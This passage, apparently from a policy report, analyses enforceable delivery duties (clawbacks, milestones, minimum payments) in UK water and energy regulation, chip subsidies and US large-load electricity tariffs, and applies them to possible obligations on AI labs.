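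Enforcement also depends on who holds the money while the work is unfinished. With a clawback, the regulator must recover money that the company already has and may have spent. With milestone payments, the state pays only when the company reaches each agreed stage. A licence gives the state something it can revoke until the licence expires.

### Price control deliverables in energy and water

Britain's energy and water regulators call these duties price control deliverables. Ofgem's *Price Control Deliverable Reporting Requirements and Methodology* (2026) ties funding to outputs named in a network's licence. If an output is missing, late or below specification, Ofgem can change the amount or timing of the allowance.

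The latest price controls for electricity transmission and gas networks run from April 2026 to March 2031. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) approves an initial £28.7 billion of a possible investment of around £90 billion, and holds back most of the rest until the need for each project is clearer. For gas transmission, Ofgem will also check more closely that the company finishes the work, and will return the cost to customers if it doesn't.

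The gas transmission company keeps 39% of any underspending and returns the rest to customers, so it could keep £39 million by skipping £100 million of work. Making the work a deliverable removes that profit, because skipping it also cuts the company's allowance by £100 million and leaves no underspending to share.

Oxera's *RIIO-2 Final Determinations*, on the previous controls, describes two kinds of deliverable. For "mechanistic" deliverables, Ofgem multiplies the missing volume of work by a unit cost. For "evaluative" ones, the exact work is unclear and Ofgem has to assess each case in depth.

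Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, relies mainly on counting. Five companies appealed against its controls for 2025 to 2030 to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations Volume 3* (2026) reports that clawback covers 80% of the money for improvements but only 8% of the money for running and maintaining existing assets. Penalties and rewards for timing cover 40% and 6%. The formulas are

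**clawback per missing unit = allowance ÷ units promised**

**penalty per unit per year late = clawback per unit × cost of capital**

Suppose a company gets £100 million to install 200,000 water meters, or £500 a meter. If it never installs 20,000 of them, it returns £10 million. If it installs those 20,000 a year late and the cost of capital is 4%, it pays £20 a meter, or £0.4 million. That is roughly what it gained by keeping the money for a year, so the penalty removes the profit from delay but barely punishes it.

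The reward for installing a meter on time is £6.67, a third of the late penalty. A company therefore breaks even if it installs three out of four meters on time, and loses money if it installs fewer.

In August 2026 Ofwat proposed similar rules for extra projects that companies had asked to add to their plans. Ofwat's *PR24 cost change process* (2026) would let a company keep the allowance for most of these projects if it has spent at least 60% of it by March 2030. The company would then have until 2035 to finish the project, though late penalties may apply. With an allowance of £50 million, a company that had spent £30 million would keep its funding, while one that had spent £29 million would have to return all of it. This gives companies just below the threshold an incentive to bring forward spending before the deadline.

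For ageing assets such as pumps and treatment works, Ofwat also proposes a "use it or lose it" rule. A company that completes every named scheme for £90 million out of an allowance of £100 million has to return the other £10 million. That protects customers from inflated estimates but removes any reward for doing the work cheaply.

One proposed deliverable covers new water supplies that United Utilities, the water company for north-west England, plans for data centre sites in East Manchester. The company would have to add an agreed amount of water, in megalitres a day, and recover the cost from the data centre developers. For example, if it promised 20 megalitres a day and £60 million of revenue but supplied only 15 megalitres, it would return a quarter of the money, £15 million. If the developers then paid only £40 million of the remaining £45 million, it would return another £5 million.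 This protects other customers even if the data centres never open, and gives the company a strong reason to get firm contracts before it builds.

### How the water duties are working

The five companies that appealed said the rules were too rigid, but none objected to the principle of paying money back. Southern Water argued that Ofwat had moved from rewarding outcomes to prescribing outputs, which would discourage new methods. For example, a company that had promised three storage tanks might find it cheaper to stop spills by repairing the sewers upstream, but it would still have to build the tanks or lose the funding. Economic Insight's *Price Control Deliverables at PR24* (2024), a consultancy report that takes the companies' side, adds that deliverables bring a one-sided risk that could raise the cost of finance.

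If a company's £100 million scheme has a one-in-ten chance of failing for reasons outside the company's control after the money is spent, the expected loss is £10 million, with no matching gain. A regulator can compensate for this by allowing a slightly higher return, or reduce the risk by excusing delays the company didn't cause. Ofwat told the CMA that it needed deliverables to hold companies to account for a record level of investment. The CMA left all the deliverables unchanged, partly because Ofwat had by then issued guidance that made them more flexible.

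The main clawback comes after March 2030, so there is no record yet of how often Ofwat will use it under these controls. The first progress reports come from the companies, with some outside checking. Yorkshire Water's *Price Control Deliverables Progress Report* (2026), for example, includes an assurance statement from the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis. Pennon's *Delivery Plan Progress Report 2025–26* rates 92% of investment programmes at South West Water, and all of those at the Bristol and SES businesses, as on track or with agreed changes. South West Water replaced 26.8 kilometres of water main in the first year and says it is on track for 284.1 kilometres by 2029–30. To reach that total, it would have to average about 64 kilometres a year over the remaining four years, 2.4 times the first year's length.

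The Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance* is a better guide to how reliably water companies finish required work. Companies completed 93.7% of their required environmental improvements on time and failed to deliver 142 out of 2,254. These improvements are legal duties separate from Ofwat's deliverables, though the two partly overlap.

Ofwat takes money back from water companies for poor service. LBC's *Water firms set to return £240m to customers by 2030* (2026) reports Ofwat's draft plan to cut bills by a net £240 million because companies missed performance targets in 2025–26. That is a little over 1% of average annual spending in the £104 billion programme described in Ofwat's *£3.4bn of funding set to unlock further improvements for water company customers*.

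### Mobile coverage and chip factories

Mobile operators would rather build masts in cities than in villages, so governments put coverage duties in operators' radio spectrum licences. Britain's 3G licences required each operator to cover 80% of the population by the end of 2007. O2 had reached only about 76%. Ofcom, the communications regulator, threatened to cut four months off its licence, and O2 met the target during 2008. Vodafone missed a later target of 90% in 2013, when it covered 88.6%, and Ofcom gave it until the end of that year. Both operators reached their targets some months late, and Ofcom did not have to fine either of them. O2 later met a duty to bring indoor 4G to 98% of the population by the end of 2017.

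The American company Dish promised the Federal Communications Commission that it would offer 5G to 70% of the population by June 2023 or pay up to $2.2 billion. It met that target. In 2024 the commission gave Dish's parent, EchoStar, more time for the next round of building, but a new chairman reopened the matter in May 2025. By September EchoStar had agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The threat of losing its licences led EchoStar to sell the spectrum to companies more likely to use it, but the network Dish had promised as a rival to the big operators largely disappeared.

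The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in US subsidies for chip factories. The Commerce Department agrees on milestones with each company and pays as the company reaches them. It must also set start and finish dates for each project, and can recover up to the whole grant if the project is late, unless the delay was beyond the company's control. A company can also lose its grant if it expands advanced chipmaking in China within ten years. In December 2024, the department cut Samsung's planned award from $6.4 billion to about $4.7 billion after the company reduced its investment plans.

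Intel's grant shows how quickly such conditions can disappear. It won up to $7.9 billion in November 2024 and had received $2.2 billion by January 2025. Its planned factory in Ohio slipped by about five years, to 2030 or later. In August 2025 the government agreed to convert the unpaid $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion from a defence programme, into a stake of about 10% in the company. The agreement also cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion already paid. Taxpayers got shares that could rise in value but gave up most of the power to require a factory by a set date. The government had decided that Intel was too important to punish, and it could easily decide the same about a leading AI lab.

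### What a lab could owe

A lab could accept several kinds of obligation in exchange for public land, money, quick approvals or a guaranteed return. Some would be much easier for an inspector to check than others.

| Duty | Measurable result | Evidence for the inspector | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity by a date | Megawatts of working AI chips | Electricity meters and site visits | Installing old or idle chips |
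| Compute for researchers or start-ups | Chip-hours on a named type of chip | Users' own records | Offering slow chips or inconvenient hours |
| Security standards | Withstanding a test attack of agreed difficulty | Report by the outside testers | Protecting only the systems to be tested |
| Outside evaluation | Access to the final model for a set number of weeks before release | The evaluators | Providing a weaker version or too little time |
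| Safety research | Share of all chip-hours | Logs of computing jobs | Relabelling ordinary work |

A capacity duty is most like Ofwat's delivery obligation for meters, but a government has little reason to impose one where companies are already building as fast as they can. It would make more sense in a country that had guaranteed a data centre's revenue and wanted to be sure the centre was built.

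Compute provided to outside researchers is also fairly easy to count. Suppose a lab owes researchers 20 million chip-hours a year on Nvidia's H200 and supplies 15 million. At a rental price of $4.56 per chip-hour, it owes $22.8 million for the shortfall. The contract has to name the chip, because an older chip does less work in an hour. It should also let researchers use the time when they need it.

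Security and outside evaluation are closer to Oxera's evaluative deliverables, because someone has to judge whether a test was hard enough. But a lab's duty to allow the test is easy to verify, since the testers know whether they were given access and for how long.

### Orders, expectations and pledges

The fullest American attempt came in January 2025, in President Biden's last week in office. He ordered the defence and energy departments to find federal sites for data centres to train frontier models, with construction starting by 1 January 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027. Companies leasing the land would have to pay their own costs, match their electricity use with new clean power and help the government assess the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. His replacement order still offered federal land but dropped the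 clean-power and model-evaluation conditions, and the energy department chose four of its sites for data centres. No company had to meet Biden's conditions. They would have been harder to remove from a signed lease, although Intel's case suggests that even a signed agreement can change when both sides want it to.

On 23 March, the Australian government published five expectations for data centre developers, according to *Australia Demands Data Centre Operators Fund Their Own Green Energy* (2026) from The Daily Perspective, an outlet that used AI to write its articles. Developers should pay for their power and grid connections, use water carefully, create local jobs and make compute available to Australian start-ups. The expectations have no legal force, but federal regulators will give lower priority to projects that don't closely match them.

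The threat of being pushed down the queue matters to a company in a hurry and costs the government nothing, but it ends once the data centre is approved. A developer could promise cheap compute for start-ups in its application and then offer a few hours on old chips, since the published expectation, as reported, gives no quantity or price. The government could fix this by writing the promise into the approval, with a number of chip-hours and a yearly report.

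OpenAI made its best-known pledge without government involvement. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

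Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of compute would have shrunk as the company acquired more, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If that was 100,000 chips, the team was due 20,000, which would be 2% of the total once the company had a million. OpenAI never explained publicly how it would calculate the 20%. The pledge had a rough quantity and an end date, but nobody was assigned to check compliance, and the only consequence of breaking it was embarrassment.

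In 2023, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, proposed that big AI companies and public funders devote a larger share, at least a third of their AI research budgets, to safety and ethical use. They published the argument in *Science* the next year. No government appears to have made this a rule. Tom's Hardware attributes at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 to training, research and internal compute. A third of that would be at least about $2 billion. A third of the whole research budget would be larger, because that also includes salaries.

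### Vague results and relabelled spending

A water company can show an inspector a kilometre of new pipe, but a safety team may work for a year and find that its method fails, which could be a useful result. No lab could safely accept a duty to produce a successful method, and if the duty were only to publish a number of papers, labs would write papers just to meet the quota.

Ofwat has faced a milder version of this problem. It usually ties a deliverable to whatever drives the cost, such as the length of pipe. Where it can't define the work well enough, it names particular schemes or only requires the company to spend the money. A spending duty for safety research would have the same rationale and the same weakness, since money spent badly counts as much as money spent well. Independent reviewers could judge the quality of the work afterwards, as Ofgem does with evaluative deliverables,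 but a regulator would find it hard to claw back $100 million on the strength of a panel's judgement.

A spending duty also gives labs a reason to relabel existing work. Suppose a lab spends $0.6 billion of its $6 billion research budget on work that everyone would call safety research, and must now spend $2 billion. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, so the lab would do it anyway. If the lab counts $1.4 billion of that training as safety spending, it complies without changing what it does.

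Ofwat, the water regulator, has experience with companies relabelling ordinary spending as extra. If it funded only a number of repairs, a company could count its cheapest repairs as the extra ones and charge the expensive ones to its ordinary budget. Ofwat therefore wants the extra money to go to named schemes, and it proposes to take back extra funding from a company that underspends its ordinary budget. Similarly, a lab's regulator could require a list of safety projects in advance and check that spending on last year's projects hadn't fallen. It would need staff who could tell safety research from product work, and some projects are both. In practice, a duty to give outside evaluators access would probably be easier to enforce than a spending share, because a lab can't count its own staff as outside evaluators.

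### Access to chips as the state's side of the bargain

Governments usually impose delivery duties in exchange for something, such as a water company's protected territory or a mobile operator's spectrum. A lab that builds on private land with private money may want nothing from the state. A government can still impose duties by law, but then it has to enforce them without a benefit it can withhold. The next best option may be to attach duties to something labs need and governments can control, such as electricity connections or permission to build.

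In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accept oversight. A lab would tell the government about its largest training runs in advance, report on its security and share safety test results. These duties would get stricter over time, with audits of data centres and evaluation by independent bodies. Only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips.

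Belfield's case rests on how few companies are involved. He counts five to ten large AI developers and only one to three suppliers at many steps of chip production, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the nuclear export rules cover. Controlling the chip supply also gives a government lasting leverage, because a lab that wants to stay near the frontier needs new chips every year. A government that grants land or planning approval, by contrast, uses up its leverage at the start.

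The scheme depends on frontier models continuing to need huge amounts of compute in a few places, as Belfield acknowledges. Better algorithms or training spread over many smaller sites would weaken it. It also wouldn't cover existing chips unless the conditions applied to their current owners, and because labs rent much of their compute, the duty would have to bind cloud owners too. Most countries don't control the supply of chips. The United States can restrict exports of chips that American companies design, but Australia or Britain couldn't credibly threaten to withhold Nvidia's products from a Californian lab.

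### How large a penalty has to be

Where a government relies on fines, the size of the fine depends on the chance of catching a breach. A company that cares only about money will comply if

**penalty > cost of the duty ÷ chance of being caught**

Suppose the duty costs $2 billion, about a third of what Anthropic spent on research compute in half a year, and inspectors catch one breach in four. A lab that ignores the duty saves $2 billion and has a 25% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $8 billion to deter this. If a lab that is caught must also do the work, the $2 billion counts towards that total and the fine need only exceed $6 billion.

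| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 4 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.2 |
| Certain | 2 |

Ofwat can manage with clawback alone because an independent engineer can count meters, so a company that skips them is almost sure to lose the money. The same clawback would barely deter a lab that hid its breach. If the lab had a one-in-four chance of having to return $2 billion, its expected loss from cheating would be $0.5 billion.

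Fines of $8 billion are hard to impose. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and its commitments to cloud owners come out of that. A smaller lab might go bankrupt before paying, so raising the penalty beyond what it could pay would have no further effect. Legal limits are also much lower. The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, with 2025 revenue of about $4 billion, the cap would be around $120 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a fine of that size deters only breaches that save less than $30 million.

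A government could ask for a deposit before work starts, which would protect it if the lab went bankrupt. But if the lab's investors require a 12% return and the deposit earns 4%, locking up $8 billion costs the lab $0.64 billion a year, almost a third of the cost of the duty.

Better inspection is usually cheaper. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared job. Suppose a lab must reserve 10,000 chips for outside researchers and secretly uses 1,000 of them itself. If the auditor tests 30 at random and can recognise misuse, the chance of missing every misused chip is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The penalty needed to enforce a $2 billion duty then falls from $8 billion to about $2.1 billion. The challenge shows only that a chip is busy, so the auditor would also need the researchers'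 booking records to recognise misuse. The method would not show whether a training job should be classified as safety work.

In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, a group of British MPs, reaches a similar conclusion about water companies. The committee wants clear standards for how often inspectors visit and more checking of the data that companies supply. For repeated or serious failures, it prefers faster intervention, backed by a real threat of special administration, to ever larger fines. In special administration, a court appoints someone to run a failing company so that customers still get water.

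A lab's customers can usually switch to another model, so a government has less need to keep the lab running. It may also have no legal power to take over the lab's management, and the nearest equivalent would be to suspend the lab's purchases of new chips. A suspension would hurt the lab most when it was growing fastest, and the regulator wouldn't have to calculate a fine. But it would also hurt the customers waiting for that capacity, and a government that released Intel from its milestones might hesitate to impose one.

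## Minimum payments and cost rules for the power that data centres need

American regulators already attach conditions to the grid connections that data centres usually need. These conditions determine who pays when a utility builds infrastructure for a data centre that then uses far less power than its developer promised.

### Long-lived plant for a short-lived customer

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power station for one data centre. The station will last 40 years and the allowed return is 8%, so the charge in the first year is $105 million, before fuel and other running costs. The data centre closes after five years, when $875 million of the station's cost is still in the asset base. The charge for the sixth year is $95 million. If the regulator leaves the station in the base, the utility's one million other customers each pay $95 that year for a stranded asset. If other buyers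 will pay $60 million a year for the station's output, the cost falls to $35 each.

In August 2025 Louisiana's regulator approved three gas-fired power stations, costing about $3 billion, that the utility Entergy is building mainly for Meta's data centre there. Meta's contract with Entergy runs for 15 years, but such stations usually last at least 30. Meta's lease on the data centre runs for only four years at a time.

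Utilities also have to guess which proposed projects will be built. A developer may ask for power at several sites and build at one, or reserve a connection in the hope of selling the site to a cloud owner. In central Ohio, peak demand in 2023 was about 4,000 megawatts (MW). News From The States reports that data centres had signed agreements for another 4,000 MW by 2030, and that developers had proposed 30,000 MW more. In Pennsylvania, over 100 data centres had reportedly been proposed by August 2026, but the state's environment department had received permit applications for only 20.

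A utility that earns a return on what it builds has little incentive to question a customer's forecast. Glosser (2026), in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, notes that some data centres have shrunk or disappeared after a utility committed to new infrastructure.

### How a large-load tariff works

A large-load tariff is a set of special terms for very big electricity customers. One of the best known covers data centres served by AEP Ohio, the utility for central Ohio. Ohio's utility commission, PUCO (2025), approved it in July 2025, adopting a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others. It applies to new loads above 25 MW, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. AEP Ohio owns power lines but not power stations, so the tariff protects other customers from the cost of unneeded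 lines and substations.

A customer reserves capacity, has up to four years to build up to it, and must then stay for at least another eight years. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* lists the steps as 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of the reserved capacity in the first four years.

During the contract, the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity (the most power it may draw at one time), whether or not it uses it. According to the law firm Vorys, the minimum for the largest data centres is 85% of the capacity they reserved, up from 65% under the previous terms. Energy is billed separately, although the company's own summary describes the minimum as 85% of the energy a customer signs up for.

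Suppose a data centre reserves 200 MW and never draws more than 100 MW. The charge for capacity in this example is $10 per kilowatt per month, an assumed rate chosen for easy arithmetic. With the 85% minimum, the yearly bill is

**200,000 kW × 85% × $10 × 12 = $20.4 million**

| Minimum payment | Capacity billed (MW) | Yearly bill ($ million) | Monthly cost per kilowatt used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.0 | $10 |
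| 65% | 130 | 15.6 | $13 |
| 85% | 170 | 20.4 | $17 |

The customer pays $8.4 million a year for capacity it doesn't use. If it had reserved 120 MW, its bill would have been $12.2 million, so the tariff gives developers a reason to make honest forecasts. But a customer using 100 MW can go up to 170 MW without paying more for capacity, so it has less reason to switch off old chips or cut demand on a hot afternoon.

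A minimum payment is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt, and many developers set up a separate company for each site. AEP Ohio therefore asks for collateral. Vorys explains that stricter collateral requirements apply unless the customer has credit ratings of A- and A3 from the two main agencies and cash of more than ten times the collateral. For collateral of $60 million, the customer would need over $600 million in cash. Google could easily meet both conditions, unlike a start-up developer.

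The last part is the exit fee, which equals three years of minimum payments, or $61.2 million in the example. Data Center Frontier reports that a customer can pay the fee to leave only after eight years. A data centre that closed at the end of year eight would otherwise owe $81.6 million for the remaining four years, so paying the fee would save it a quarter of that.

If the 85% minimum also applies to each step of the build-up, the 200 MW customer has promised to pay at least $221 million over 12 years. That strongly discourages customers from reserving power without firm plans to use it. In the autumn of 2025, after the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio said requests in its queue had fallen from 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW. Some of the projects that dropped out would probably never have been built. Others may have moved to a state with easier terms, but the total does not show how many.

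Twelve years is still short for equipment that lasts 40. Suppose a utility used a similar contract to pay for the $1 billion power station. Repaying investors in equal yearly payments at 8% would take $84 million a year over 40 years, or $133 million a year over 12. If the regulator bases the charge on 40 years, other customers still carry most of the risk after year 12. If it uses 12 years, the data centre pays 58% more each year, and any later user gets a station that the data centre has already paid for.

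### Objections in Ohio

The data centre industry opposed the tariff, and the commission rejected a rival settlement that data centre companies had backed. Manufacturers objected too. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) says that neither the utility nor the commission produced any analysis showing that costs would shift to other customers without the tariff. The association's expert witness testified that the tariff could create several billion dollars of new costs for those customers. The association also points out that AEP told investors the contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue.

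A minimum payment is meant to raise money from data centres, so higher revenue doesn't settle much. Other customers benefit only if the commission counts that money when it next sets their prices, and until then shareholders can keep it. The complaint about missing analysis is stronger, because the case for the tariff rests on a cost shift that someone should have measured.

### Idaho and Pennsylvania

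Idaho requires electricity customers that add large loads to pay their full cost of service, but leaves the terms to each contract. *New large load and ratepayer protection*, the Idaho Legislature's enacted text of House Bill 911, covers contracts signed from 1 July 2026 that raise a customer's demand by 50 MW or more within five years. The state commission must approve the contract before the utility can serve the customer under it, and has 270 days to decide. The application must include a "no harm test", which assesses how the new load will affect existing customers' rates. The customer's full cost includes its share of power stations and lines that the utility would not have needed "but for" the new load. The customer must also provide financial security. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting one site across several connections, and the commission checks at every general rate case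 that the customer is still paying its full cost.

The "but for" rule leaves room for argument about which costs a data centre caused. Suppose a data centre needs 300 MW and the utility keeps a 15% reserve for breakdowns, so the utility needs 345 MW of new plant. It builds a 400 MW station for $1 billion because that is the standard size. The data centre clearly caused the need for the first 300 MW and arguably for the next 45 MW. The last 55 MW, which account for $137.5 million of the cost, may be useful to other customers in a few years or may never be needed. Glosser raises a similar question about reserve capacity and expects the answers in individual cases to influence where companies build.

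Pennsylvania has two sets of rules. One is a model tariff that its utility commission published in May 2026 for utilities to adapt. The National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* lists its main terms as a threshold of 50 MW, a minimum payment of 80%, and a contract of at least five years after the build-up. The exit fee is the larger of the utility's unrecovered costs and all the remaining minimum payments. At the assumed rate of $10 per kilowatt, a 200 MW customer leaving four years early would owe at least $76.8 million, compared with $61.2 million under the Ohio formula.

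In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued *Executive Order 2026-05*, which uses state environmental permits as leverage over developers of data centres with a peak demand above 25 MW. A developer that signs a binding agreement with the environment department can have its permits reviewed as it applies for them. Otherwise, the department won't start its review until every local approval and water permit is in place, and the developer also loses a sales tax exemption.

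According to the National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers* (2026), a developer must promise to secure enough supply for its full peak demand, pay all the grid costs it causes, and buy a rising share of its energy from clean in-state sources, from 10% at first to 32% by 2035. The state can audit the site, and breaches bring automatic penalties. The developer accepts these enforceable delivery obligations in return for faster permitting.

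The governor can't set electricity prices, so on that subject the order only directs his special counsel to argue before the commission. For example, the counsel is to ask that utilities cut off data centres before any other customers in an emergency, unless a data centre has secured new capacity for its whole demand.

### The federal pledge and the federal bills

Seven of the largest AI companies have signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy new power supply and to pay for all the grid upgrades their data centres need. Shapiro's order notes that the pledge is non-binding. As with OpenAI's promise of compute for safety research, nobody outside the companies decides whether they have kept it.

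The Ratepayer Protection Act was meant to write the pledge into law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*, it would only require each state regulator to consider a standard under which data centres of 100 MW or more pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. A state could reject the standard. In July, Davidson and Portuondo (2026) reported in *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* that Google and Microsoft supported the bill. The House passed it on 16 September by 417 to 3.

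Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections, after a campaign in which anger about data centres and electricity prices played a large part. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. Unless it votes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Congress passed a broader law after the elections, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December. Most of it speeds up permits for power stations, pipelines and transmission lines, but it also requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to revise transmission pricing so that large data centres pay for the infrastructure they need, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). TechRadar's *US AI data centers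 over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) puts the threshold for the law's financial protections at 20 MW.

This changes FERC's position. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* reports that FERC's June order on large users declined to take over regulation of their grid connections from the states. How much the new law adds depends on the rules FERC writes, and state commissions will still decide most of what a local utility charges. Some opponents expect the law to bring more data centres because it makes the power stations that supply them easier to build.

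| Rule | Data centres covered | Main requirement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio tariff | Above 25 MW | Pay for up to 85% of reserved capacity | Binding |
| Idaho House Bill 911 | Increase of 50 MW or more | Pay full cost and provide security | Binding |
| Pennsylvania model tariff | 50 MW or more | Pay for at least 80% of reserved capacity | Guidance for utilities |
| Pennsylvania executive order | Above 25 MW | Secure supply and pay all grid costs | Voluntary, with slower permits for those who refuse |
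| White House pledge | Seven companies | Provide new supply and pay for upgrades | None |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 MW or more | States must consider a full-cost standard | Passed by the House only |
| Affordability and Jobs Act | Above 20 MW | FERC must set cost rules | Law since December 2026 |

### Whether data centres have raised bills

US electricity prices rose by more than 6% in the year to November 2026 and by 39% over five years, faster than other prices, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Gas prices, storm repairs and the replacement of old lines also raise bills, so the national figure can't show how much data centres contributed.

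The strongest evidence of an effect comes from PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania, Virginia, most of Ohio and several other states. PJM holds auctions that set what power stations are paid to be available in a future year. WHYY's *Pa. electric utility agrees to data center protections for ratepayers* reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in 2023 to $269.92 a year later, and reached the permitted maximum of $333 in December 2025. If suppliers pass on the whole price, the annual cost to a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak rises from about $32 to about $365.

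PJM's independent market monitor estimated the data centres' share of auction costs by recalculating the auctions without their demand. According to the estimate cited in Shapiro's order, data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions. The effect is large because every power station receives the same price. If 100,000 MW of demand sets a price of $100 per megawatt-day, and 5,000 MW of new data centres push it to $200, the daily cost rises from $10 million to $21 million. The data centres pay $1 million of the increase, and everyone else pays the other $10 million, mostly to power stations that already existed.

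The monitor's figure includes capacity charges paid by businesses and data centres as well as households. The monitor also assumed that, without data centres, the owners of power stations would have offered the same plants at the same prices, though some plants might have closed.

Other researchers find little harm, or even a benefit. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared American states between 2019 and 2024, and found that average electricity prices tended to rise less, after inflation, where electricity use had grown more. In 2024 Virginia's legislative research commission, JLARC, found that data centres there were paying the costs they caused at the time. But it estimated that, with future growth, a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could be paying an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, not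 counting inflation. A study by the consultancy E3 found that Amazon's data centres brought utilities more revenue than they cost to serve, but Amazon had commissioned it. Consumer advocates in Pennsylvania, who have no such interest, told WHYY that past charges to households for new data centre lines had been minimal.

Both kinds of result can be right. The hypothetical network used earlier collects $1.65 billion a year on 50 billion kilowatt-hours, or 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres add 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and serving them takes $1 billion of new lines, the yearly cost rises by $105 million and the price falls to 2.9 cents. If the lines cost $5 billion, the price rises to 3.6 cents. The new customers lower everybody's price as long as the lines cost less than about $3.1 billion. Data centres that used spare capacity in the 2010s helped lower prices for other customers,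 but the next ones may need new lines and power stations.

Wiser's figures end in 2024, so they miss PJM's higher capacity prices, which did not reach bills until June 2025. Cheap power also attracts data centres, so demand may have grown in some of the states with the slowest price rises because their power was already cheap. There is good evidence that data centres have raised bills in PJM's territory since 2025, but not much evidence that they did so across the country before that.

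A minimum payment for wires does not address the auction price. PJM is planning a separate "backstop" auction to secure more supply, and Pennsylvania's governor wants data centres to bear its costs. His order would protect other customers even if a data centre became insolvent, in which case the remaining data centres or the utility's shareholders would presumably have to pay its share.

### What this costs a lab

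At a rough industry figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the 200 MW data centre in the example costs $10 billion, of which about $6.5 billion is chips and other equipment. Over five years, that equipment depreciates by $1.3 billion a year. The minimum payment of $20.4 million is 1.6% of this, and would be less than 5% even at three times the rate, so a lab that wants the chips will sign. The tariff matters much more to a developer with no tenant or chips, for whom $221 million may be more than the whole company is worth.

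Large-load rules therefore charge for the power connection and discourage speculative projects, but they don't limit the number of chips or set a return on them. Often the lab doesn't sign the power contract. If Anthropic leases computing capacity from a partner that supplies the site and power, the partner owes the minimum payment and recovers it through the rent.

Delay can cost a lab far more than the tariff. If a lab already has its chips, each three months without power uses up $325 million of their value, as much as 16 years of minimum payments. A lab should be willing to accept strict payment terms in return for an early connection. Pennsylvania offers roughly this exchange with its permits. Idaho's 270-day review could matter more to an AI company than any charge the commission approves.

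### Data centres that generate their own power

A data centre can avoid the utility by building its own power station, usually a gas-fired one. SpaceX's Colossus site in Memphis used gas turbines while it waited for more grid power, and in July 2025 the county health department issued permits for 15 of them. Under the new federal law, operators must plan either to pay for the extra demand they create or to build their own supply, according to KSL's *Trump signs Sen. Mike Lee's permitting reform bill into law*.

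Idaho's rule covers only electricity from a public utility, so it does not apply to a data centre with no grid connection, and there is no utility bill on which to charge a minimum. Households are safer in one respect, because the owner takes the loss if the data centre closes. But its gas turbines burn fuel that other people want, and neighbours breathe the exhaust even if the data centre covers the full cost of its power. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) describes on-site generation as a fast-growing and often highly polluting source of power.

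Many sites will want both their own power station and a grid connection for when it breaks down. A utility then has to build a 200 MW line for a customer that may need it for three days a year. If the utility charged only for power used, the customer would pay almost nothing in most months. With an 85% minimum on 200 MW of reserved back-up, the customer pays the same $20.4 million as before. Pennsylvania's model tariff partly addresses this problem by ignoring on-site generation when it measures a customer's size, so a 200 MW data centre with 160 MW of its own turbines counts as 200 MW rather than 40 MW and stays above the threshold.

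For a site with no grid connection, the remaining control is the environmental permit. Turbines need one even without a utility, so a state that writes its conditions into permits, as Pennsylvania now does, can regulate data centres that a tariff doesn't cover.

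## Permits, caps and taxes on new computing capacity

A state that issues environmental permits can attach conditions to them or stop issuing them, as Texas did in the autumn of 2026. Freezes, caps and taxes target how much a company builds rather than its prices or profits, so the regulator doesn't have to determine an asset base or allowed return, but it does have to judge how much computing capacity is too much.

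### Certificates of need

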